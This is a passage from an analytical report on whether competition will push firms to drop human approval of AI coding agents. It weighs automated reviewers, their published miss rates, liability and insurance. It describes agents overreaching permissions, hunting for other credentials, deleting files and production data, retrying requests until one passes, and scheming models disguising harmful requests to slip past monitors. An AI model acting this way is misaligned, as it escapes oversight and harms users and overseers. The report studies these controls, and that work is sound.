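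A firm can also speed up its approvals without removing them. The trade publication VKTR quotes practitioners who recommend approving routine steps automatically and designing requests so that a person can answer them with one click. In the earlier queue, adding a second approver cut the average wait for an answer from two hours to eight minutes.

Suppose that, in the two-shop game, a shop can hire extra approvers for 1 a year and become as fast as a shop without approvals. If its rival has removed approvals, the shop earns 9 by hiring, 8 by removing its own approvals and 6 by continuing to wait. If its rival still waits, the shop earns 14 by hiring. Hiring is then the best choice whatever the rival does, and competition leads to faster approvals rather than their removal.

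This works only while the approvers cost the shop less than the 2 a year it would lose by removing approvals. More reliable agents reduce that loss, and once it falls below 1, removal becomes the better choice again. Extra staff may also fail to close the gap if agents need an answer every few seconds. The argument for removal is therefore stronger for frequent, routine actions than for a once-a-day deployment.

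### Can a firm sell trust?

Customers may prefer a firm that keeps people in charge. Suppose they move business worth 4 from a firm without approvals to one that has them. If only one firm removes its approvals, it now earns 9 and the other earns 10, so keeping them is the best choice whatever the rival does. If customers move business worth only 2.5, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one drops approvals to offer speed while the other keeps them to offer care.

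*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a similar possibility, in which firms that ignore safety may be found out and lose all their sales. In its model, firms share the market in proportion to their speed. Against a careful rival, a firm that doubles its speed by skipping precautions would raise its share from one half to two thirds. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions, skipping them pays only if the chance of being found out is below 25%.

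But customers can reward approvals only if they know about them. Catalini and colleagues expect buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked to choose the cheaper product, which drives careful sellers out. They also expect buyers to pay more for labels such as "human-approved" if these are hard to fake. A business customer can demand approval records in a contract, but an online shopper probably won't ask who approved the shop's latest deployment. Trust is therefore more likely to protect approvals in business software or banking than in products whose buyers never see how the firm works.

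### When the firm pays for its own mistakes

A firm that removes approvals may lose data, customers or working time. Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?* warns that firms that adopt agents in the wrong order can lose the gain to incidents and repairs. Such losses slow the firm down, so removing approvals may not produce the speed that was supposed to win customers.

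But the two-shop game already includes some harm to the firm. Each shop loses 2 a year by removing approvals and does so anyway, because it gains 5 if it is faster than its rival and loses 4 if it is slower. Keeping approvals is the best choice whatever the rival does only if the loss from removing them exceeds 5. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that Fudenberg and Koh found a similar threshold in their model, where firms race indefinitely if risk is low and don't race at all if it is high.

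*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people respond when the risk is their own. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but also built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers attribute unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just to a taste for risk. A company has lawyers, insurers and budgets that the participants lacked, so it may respond more cautiously.

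Timing may also weaken the deterrent. Competitors can see a rival's faster releases at once, but a hidden fault in its payment system may take months to cause a loss. Until then, they see only the benefit of removing approvals. Even after the fault comes to light, the rival's loss depends on how much of the damage the law and its contracts make it pay for.

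## The case for replacing human approvers with automated reviewers

The two-shop game gives each shop a choice between waiting for a person and deploying without a check. An automated reviewer is a third option that can judge an action in seconds and costs much less than an engineer's attention. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer one and claim that it can also make agents safer. They argue that people who face dozens of approval requests a day stop reading them or turn them off, so a machine that examines every request may block more harmful actions than the people it replaces.

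Trębacz and colleagues say that constant approval requests lead users to set broad standing rules, grant full access, and approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used bypass mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode first sorts actions by whether a model needs to review them. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. The user's existing narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Everything else goes to the reviewer model, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and requests to start more agents.

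The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the model examines the same request again, reasoning step by step, and can overrule the filter. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full process blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of overreaching actions that the reviewer missed, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of real examples.

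Anthropic shows the reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes tool output because files and web pages can contain prompt injections, which are hostile instructions meant to take control of the agent. A separate scanner looks for these injections and warns the agent. The drawback is that the reviewer has less information. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

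Auto mode treats anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorised until the user permits it. Suppose the online shop's agent can't reach a test database because its password has expired, so it searches the computer for another one. Auto mode should block the search, because the developer never offered the agent other passwords and any it finds may belong to a different job. The agent is then told why it was blocked and looks for a safer route. The user has to step in only after repeated blocks.

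The reviewer has no discretion over a few actions. By August 2026, Anthropic had put sending code or secrets to outsiders in a category that the reviewer should never approve. To send them, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's Auto-review runs only when Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox. A separate agent considers the user's request, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It can approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. OpenAI uses a separate agent for review because it trains the main agent to finish tasks, so the main agent may try to get around a checkpoint.

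The automated reviewer gives a reason for each refusal so that Codex can look for a safer route. Trębacz and colleagues write that repeated refusals stop the run, partly to keep the agent from submitting requests until one passes.

Auto-review does not check commands that stay inside Codex's sandbox, so a firm that makes the sandbox more permissive gets fewer interruptions but also less review.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

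The table collects the error rates that the two companies have published. A blank means that the company gives no number of cases.

| Reviewer | Test | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Real actions by agents at Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
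| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that OpenAI users had approved | | 0.9% refused |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overreach | | 9.7% missed |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by an outside firm | | 7% missed |

Anthropic considers the 17% its most honest figure because these agents went too far while actually trying to solve a user's problem. That is about 9 misses in 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

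In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. People have an advantage here because the developer who typed the instruction knows what it meant, while the reviewer has to infer the meaning from a few sentences.

OpenAI's 90.3% catch rate for overreach comes from synthetic cases, because its ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions. Such rates depend heavily on which cases the testers include. For prompt injections, Auto-review caught 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% once OpenAI added categories such as destructive deletion. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse.

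The 0.9% refusal rate may overstate false blocks. OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, and some of those users may have approved requests they should have refused.

When harmful actions are rare, even a reviewer with a low false-block rate will block many more harmless actions than harmful ones. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer with auto mode's error rates would block about 40 harmless actions for each harmful one it encountered. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false block, and nobody has to wait. But it means that the number of blocks is a poor measure of safety. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but most of those blocks could be mistakes.

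### Later and outside tests

Anthropic paid for outside testing of auto mode and used it to improve the product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tested auto mode again on attacks it had kept back. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately harsh, so the miss rate on ordinary work could be quite different.

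Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran in bypass mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, and the test shows little about what the reviewer adds. Auto-review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate by about two thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

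Researchers with no stake in auto mode have tested it on harder material. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) used 128 prompts, covering 253 actions, that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. According to Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, the study mainly found that auto mode let unsafe actions through, although it also blocked some safe ones. People may disagree about which actions to allow when instructions are this vague, but users often give agents vague instructions.

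Serdar and Mertayak, of the company AgentDock, gave 30 model configurations 106 workplace decisions, based largely on public incidents, along with all the evidence needed to make them. The models wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe actions and wrongly held back 28.1% of the authorised ones. In one scenario, an agent was about to send debt notices to 12,400 people by a method that a legal check had found unlawful, and every configuration stopped it. In a companion scenario, 24 of the 30 configurations also stopped a single notice that signed checks had confirmed was lawful and correct.

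These were general models answering a test prompt, so the results don't give error rates for auto mode or Auto-review. The labels are also debatable. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own answers with the majority view of three raters, wrongful holds rose to 41.1%. Still, the pattern is relevant to the pressure to remove human approval. A reviewer can pass most coding actions quickly because they look harmless, but an authorised payment or legal notice looks dangerous even when it's correct. A reviewer that often stops such actions will send them back to a person.

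More capable models may or may not solve this. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at detecting risk and understanding what users wanted. Serdar and Mertayak found that stronger models often held back too much, and that extra reasoning helped weak reviewers but did little for good ones.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The best-known evidence that machines review better than people comes from Anthropic. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands were never run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

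The testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. The table breaks these totals down.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. This suggests that people and machines make similar mistakes, which limits how often each can catch the other's.

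Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but part of the drop may instead reflect who was answering late in a session, because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner.

### What a person adds to the reviewer

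A firm that already has auto mode gains only the catches that auto mode would have missed. In this experiment the testers added 6 in 1,053, or 0.57%. With the earlier assumptions that an approval costs $4 and 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the break-even rule gives:

$4 / (0.0001 × 0.0057) ≈ $7 million

Asking such a person as well would save the firm money only if a harmful action cost it more than about $7 million. Six is a small count, so by chance alone the true threshold could be anywhere from roughly $3 million to $19 million. If the firm asks only at the sandbox boundary, where the chance of harm was 1 in 720 in the earlier example, the threshold falls to about $500,000.

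Better approvers would lower these figures, but even a perfect one could stop at most 116 more commands, the 11% of the total that auto mode allowed. The break-even threshold would then be about $363,000 for an average action, compared with $40,000 without auto mode. A good automated reviewer therefore makes human approval about nine times harder to justify on cost, however careful the approver is.

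The reviewer is much easier to justify. If a check costs 1 cent and each false block costs $1 in lost work, auto mode's false-block rate adds 0.4 cents per action. A reviewer that catches 83% of harmful actions then pays for itself whenever a harmful action would cost more than about $170. A firm can afford to run it on thousands of actions that wouldn't justify an engineer's time. A rival gains little by dropping a check this cheap and quick, so competition should threaten automated review much less than human approval.

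### How far the experiment carries

Anthropic sells auto mode and designed the comparison. An independent team might have chosen different commands, testers or success criteria. Anthropic also aimed to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, which is a lower standard than matching a trained engineer who is responsible for the system.

The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own work at risk. People who might lose a week's work, or their job, would probably read more carefully. But the testers also knew somebody was watching, which usually makes people more careful.

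Planting the commands could have changed the result in either direction. A command unrelated to the task should stand out to anyone reading. But testers might also have assumed that an odd command was part of the exercise, and they lacked the knowledge of a project that helps its owner notice when something is wrong. Auto mode may also have benefited from clear-cut cases, since it missed 11% of these commands but 17% of the real overreaching actions in the March test.

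Anthropic reports only catch rates for this experiment, not how many harmless commands either side would have blocked. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The false-block rates from real traffic make it unlikely that auto mode's catch rate came from blocking indiscriminately, but those rates come from a different test.

None of this easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points. Testers would have had to catch six and a half times as many commands to match auto mode. An automated reviewer probably does better than ordinary users on routine prompts. The study is much weaker evidence about a named engineer who approves one deployment a day.

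### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic supports the experiment with the rejection rates described earlier, 3% for single actions and 39% for plans. But if 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a user who rejected only harmful actions would reject 0.01% of actions. Users reject 300 times as many single actions, presumably because they often want the agent to do something else.

The design of the prompts may contribute to the gap as much as user fatigue does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent intends, so a user can object if it seems wrong. The same user may have no way to judge a command that runs a script they haven't seen.

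*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the software approved actions automatically because the user had switched approval prompts off, which the paper attributes to the sheer number of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports fell into both groups.

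Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A serious action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

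These percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags each kind. The two groups of users may also have given their agents different work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but can't establish it.

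A survey of 203 developers provides independent evidence on attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Careful code review evidently doesn't carry over to the actions the agent takes along the way, and the effects of those actions may never appear in the code.

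Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear of more incidents, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

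The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample doesn't represent all developers. But it has no connection to a seller of automated review, and it finds inattention among people working on their own projects, which partly addresses the doubt about Anthropic's practice environment.

Automated review can also cover sessions that never ask a human for approval, an advantage that catch rates leave out. If 100 harmful actions were spread evenly across Claude Code sessions, a quarter of which start in bypass mode, approvers who catch 13.6% of the actions in the other sessions would stop about 10. Approvers who catch 90% would stop about 68. An automated reviewer that misses 17% would stop 83 if everybody used it. It can therefore miss a larger share of the harmful actions it reviews than a good approver would and still prevent more harm, provided that the people who now bypass approvals accept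 it.

Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files. Sottiaux says this happened most often when full access was on and neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was in use.

### Repairing human review

Mitchell and colleagues accept that people are bad at approving agents' actions, but they blame the systems people have to work with. They sum up the effect of these systems as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user must pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of technical detail and judge each request as an expert would, all through an interface built around the agent.

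Part of the case for automated reviewers rests on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes this worse, because people who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to agree with it. Wu and colleagues also review earlier research showing that people often don't understand permission requests, pay less attention to a warning each time it returns, and monitor automation less closely when they have other work.

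The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues expect matches what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as evidence that an agent acted well and train it on them. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent will learn to write requests that way, which will make careful review even rarer.

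Their remedies change the approver's job. At the online shop, the engineer might have to write down what could go wrong before seeing the agent's recommendation. The software could group related changes, so that the engineer judges one coherent piece of work instead of thirty fragments. The shop could rotate approvers, enforce breaks and have engineers do some work without AI to keep up their skills. It could stop rewarding approvers for how much work they approve. It could plant known errors and give approvers who miss one a rest or more training. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind, and a firm could run a small one on its own staff.

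Some findings suggest that better design would help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code were less likely to wave through four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This is only a correlation, and careful developers may be more likely both to inspect code and to question risky actions.

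Mitchell and colleagues drew their remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction and did not test them on agent approvals. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance. Better review can also be slower, which leaves it vulnerable to the competitive pressure it is meant to withstand.

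A redesigned checkpoint could still be worth the money. If it cost $8 instead of $4 but raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 50%, the loss at which it breaks even would fall from $294,000 to $160,000. A firm that measures only approval latency would see the doubled cost but not the higher catch rate.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act. They also dispute the claim that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, saying that nobody has shown this and that the training often depends on human judgements that are themselves getting worse.

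Mitchell and colleagues accept some machine help, including automated checks on matters that need no judgement and "guardian agents" that watch for signs that an approver is tiring. But while Anthropic and OpenAI treat a careless approval as a reason to hand the decision to a model, Mitchell and colleagues would try to make the human approval more careful.

### Fewer requests for people

An automated reviewer might achieve part of what Mitchell and colleagues want by saving people's attention for the requests that need it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Routine requests in the busier system use up attention the reviewer will need for the dangerous action, even though that system looks safer. This result comes from modelling, with no human approvers involved.

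In simulations from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), when each prompt made the next approval more likely, showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The best policy depends on how quickly people tire, which had to be assumed in the simulations.

Current products meet this condition only partly. In the OpenAI example, 3 of 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user, few enough for anyone to read carefully. But Auto-review had already refused all 3. A person who sees only refusals can correct a false block but can't catch a harmful action that the reviewer allowed. To catch those, a firm must specify in advance some decisions that will go to a person whatever the reviewer concludes.

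Automation bias could also weaken that arrangement. If an engineer sees in the prompt that the automated reviewer found no problem, they may look less closely than if no machine had checked. A firm could hide the verdict until the engineer has decided, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing with agents' recommendations, but it would lose some of the speed.

### High stakes and concealed intent

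Neither company claims that its reviewer can take over every decision. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approved every action. It added that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

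Auto mode is now the default, so it applies to users who review each action carefully as well as those who don't. Anthropic justifies the default by arguing that careful approvers are rare, and the evidence on attention supports this. But a careful approver who doesn't change the setting may be less protected than before.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's own testers found cases where it approved commands it should have refused. The company is fixing these but doesn't expect this kind of reviewer to ever offer the certainty of a fixed rule. A sandbox can block all network access every time, while a model's judgement can vary from one request to the next.

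OpenAI also says that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model might make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. OpenAI recommends other kinds of monitoring for this, such as reading the reasoning that the model writes down as it works. Anthropic's reviewer isn't given that reasoning, but it can still stop a scheming agent if the agent's action breaks one of the reviewer's rules. Anthropic said in March that it didn't see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, though it tests every model for this.

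Most human approvers would also miss concealed intent, since they see the same harmless-looking request and usually have less time to study it. A person does better when they can look beyond the request. Before a major change to the shop's payment system, an engineer can call the finance team, ask why the change is being made and withhold approval until somebody explains it. That takes far longer than five minutes, so a firm can do it only for a small number of decisions.

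## The case that firms will keep the approvals that pay for themselves

Some people argue that firms will keep human approval where errors are expensive, even if they don't care about safety for its own sake. An engineer who spends an afternoon questioning a change to an online shop's payment system costs about $200, far less than a week of wrong charges.

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people kept control of them. They expect people to keep control of AI mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

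"AI as Normal Technology" bases part of its case on how slowly organisations adopt AI for consequential work. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

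Like people who think rivals will force approvals out, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect firms to have a person approve everything an agent does. If a person must approve every action, they write, automation loses much of its benefit, and either the person starts approving without checking or a less safe competitor wins. But they expect firms to keep control in other ways, such as audits, limits on what an agent can access, and monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong. Firms would keep approvals for the few decisions where they are worth the delay.

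People who make this case also accept that companies often race to cut safety. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms did so while others bore the harm, and stopped once regulation made them pay for it. But these examples show that markets can fail for a long time before a government acts.

Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's more encouraging case. The cautious Waymo leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes. However, the comparison covers only four companies, including Tesla. A regulator could also take Cruise off the road, whereas a firm doesn't need a licence to deploy code to an online shop.

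### What they have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, apply the argument to coding agents. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has greatly sped up the building, but the other two parts still need people who understand the system. Narayanan and Kapoor think a team that shipped critical code without fully testing and understanding it would risk its own survival.

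Proponents of this view think stories of agents deleting production databases make the news because such carelessness is unusual. This is largely a judgement, since they also say that data on poorly supervised use of AI in high-stakes work is badly lacking. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, which suggests that light supervision is common, although many of those sessions may have involved throwaway projects or isolated machines.

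Narayanan and Kapoor say that if agents become reliable enough to work without supervision, societies can still choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. This differs from the argument about errors because the law would then have to supply the incentive. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan also says the whole framework applies only if there is no sudden break, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

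### Liability for an agent's acts

A firm has more reason to prevent harm to outsiders if it must pay for that harm. German judges recently applied this principle to a chatbot. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that a cosmetic surgery clinic used a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions, and that the chatbot told people the clinic's two managing directors held specialist titles they did not have. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic answerable and ordered it to stop.

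The judgment was not yet final when Eckert wrote, and the court ordered the clinic to stop making false statements, not to compensate anybody. A sensible clinic would not respond to the ruling by having someone approve every reply, since that would defeat the purpose of a chatbot. Checking the doctors' titles once and correcting the system would be much cheaper.

Firms have had little success blaming the software. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) recalls a case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. The essay argues that the law should treat AI agents like human agents, who bind their employers to the contracts they sign.

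Liability is harder to determine when an agent damages a stranger's property. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) describes the legal uncertainty after agents from several AI developers broke into other companies' systems. A California law, Assembly Bill 316, limits the defences available in cases involving AI.

The type of liability affects what an approval is worth. If a court treats the agent's actions as the firm's own, an approval saves the firm money only when it stops something harmful. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care, so a record that a person gave approval may help the firm's defence even if that person barely reviewed the action.

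### Insurance

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability. In the earlier break-even example, a careful approver was worth paying for if a harmful action would cost the firm more than about $44,000. If an insurer pays 90% of each loss and charges the same premium with or without approvals, the firm bears only a tenth of the loss, and the threshold rises to $444,000.

Insurers can reverse this by refusing cover. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, applies to commercial general liability policies, which cover a business against claims by outsiders. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses,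 including text and code. If an insurer adds the exclusion, the firm bears those losses again, and the threshold in the example returns to $44,000.

But the definition doesn't distinguish output that a person approved from output that nobody checked, so a firm with careful approvers loses its cover just like a firm without any. An insurer could reward approval directly by offering cover only if a named person approves certain actions, or by charging less when someone does, but these forms do neither.

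It is also unclear how many firms the exclusions affect. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that insurers are filing more of them, but that their actual use may become clear only as policies come up for renewal. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, points out that other policies may still pay for losses involving AI. For example, a cyber or property policy might cover business interruption if a logistics platform fails.

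### Customers who want a person

A business customer may want a named person who can explain a decision and answer for it. If the online shop sold its software to other retailers, one of them could require by contract that a named engineer approve every change to the payment system. If the shop then removed the approval, it would lose that customer, however reliable its agents were.

There is little public evidence of contracts that require a person's approval. Many customers may be satisfied with a supplier that accepts responsibility as a company and fixes whatever goes wrong, without asking who approved what. In the clearest current example of a contract that insists on a person, the supplier imposes the requirement on its customers. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, Citigroup said in October 2026 that it does not let outside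 AI agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. JPMorgan Chase took a similar position. The brokerage Charles Schwab said that 10 to 20 times a week it blocks unauthorised agents trying to move clients' money.

These banks still allow some outside services to read account data if the customer agrees. The restriction applies to moving money, where a mistake is expensive and often hard to reverse, so it fits the prediction that people will stay involved in consequential actions.

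However, banks also have a financial motive for the bans. An agent that looks for the best interest rate could move a customer's savings from an account paying about 0.1% to one paying 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Even a perfectly reliable agent would threaten that income, so banks may want the bans as much to keep cheap deposits as to prevent errors.

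### The two shops with liability

In the original game, each shop did better by removing approvals, whatever its rival did. Suppose the law now imposes an expected cost of 4 a year on any shop that removes them.

| | Second shop keeps approvals | Second shop removes them |
|---|---|---|
| First shop keeps approvals | 10, 10 | 6, 9 |
| First shop removes them | 9, 6 | 4, 4 |

If the second shop keeps its approvals, the first now earns 10 by keeping its own and 9 by removing them. If the second removes them, the first earns 6 by keeping its own and 4 by removing them. Keeping approvals is the better choice either way, so neither shop needs to trust the other or see its settings.

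Both shops keep their approvals if the liability charge is above 3. Between 2 and 3, each shop does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one keeps its approvals and the other removes them. Below 2, both remove them again. If agents make half as many harmful errors and the charge falls from 4 to 2, a shop whose rival keeps its approvals earns 11 by removing its own, assuming the other payoffs stay the same.

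The 4 is also only the extra liability from removing approvals, since a firm that keeps them still pays for the harm its approvers miss. If they catch 90% of harmful deployments, removing them adds 4 a year when the total liability without any check is about 4.4. If they catch 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the total would have to be about 29 for removal to add the same 4. Inattentive approvers reduce a firm's liability very little, so the firm has little reason to keep them.

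Liability gives a firm a reason to keep a check that works, but that check can be an automated reviewer. Suppose the first shop replaces approvers who catch 90% with a reviewer that catches 83%, which was auto mode's rate on real overreaching actions. With a total liability of 4.4, the switch adds only about 0.3 a year to the shop's expected liability. Leaving aside the reviewer's small cost, the shop earns about 12.7 if its rival waits for people and 7.7 if its rival has no checks, compared with 10 and 6 if it keeps its own approvers. Keeping human approvers pays only where they catch enough harm that the reviewer would miss.

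### Detecting, tracing and paying

Expected liability is less than the harm a firm causes, because some harm never leads to a payment:

expected liability = harm to others × share detected × share traced to the firm × share the firm pays

Suppose a shop that removes its approvals causes 10 a year of harm to other people. If those people detect 80% of the harm, trace 70% of that to the shop, and recover 70% of what they trace, the shop pays about 3.9, which is enough to preserve the approvals. If they trace half of what they detect, the shop pays 2.8, and one of the two shops removes its approvals. If they trace a quarter, it pays 1.4, and the original dilemma returns.

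Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually connect an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation systems cause. Competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more on recommendations, and neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them. A customer can trace a double delivery charge to a shop from a bank statement, as in the transport case, but may never learn which of a dozen shops leaked their address.

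Tracing an error becomes harder when several companies' agents share a task. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes systems in which one agent splits a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, often built by other firms. She argues that the emerging liability rules assume a single agent. If the shop's agent relies on a supplier's agent to calculate refunds and customers receive too little, the shop may have to compensate them and then prove that the supplier caused the error. The shop's engineer could have approved the refunds without seeing anything wrong.

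According to AIhub, the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI.

### Passing the loss to customers

A firm may be able to make somebody else pay even when everyone knows what happened. Wells Fargo did this instead of blocking agents. Its terms from 24 November 2026 treat any transaction by a customer's AI agent as authorised by the customer, as National Law Review explains, and the bank accepts no duty to monitor what the agent does. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the changes, adds that customers are responsible even if an agent exceeds its instructions. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep proof of the withdrawal and remains liable until the bank has been told.

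According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi's terms likewise hold customers responsible for what outside agents do, even if somebody hacks the agent, but customers face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, published by More, quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, on what customers should understand about using outside agents: "There's a liability transfer."

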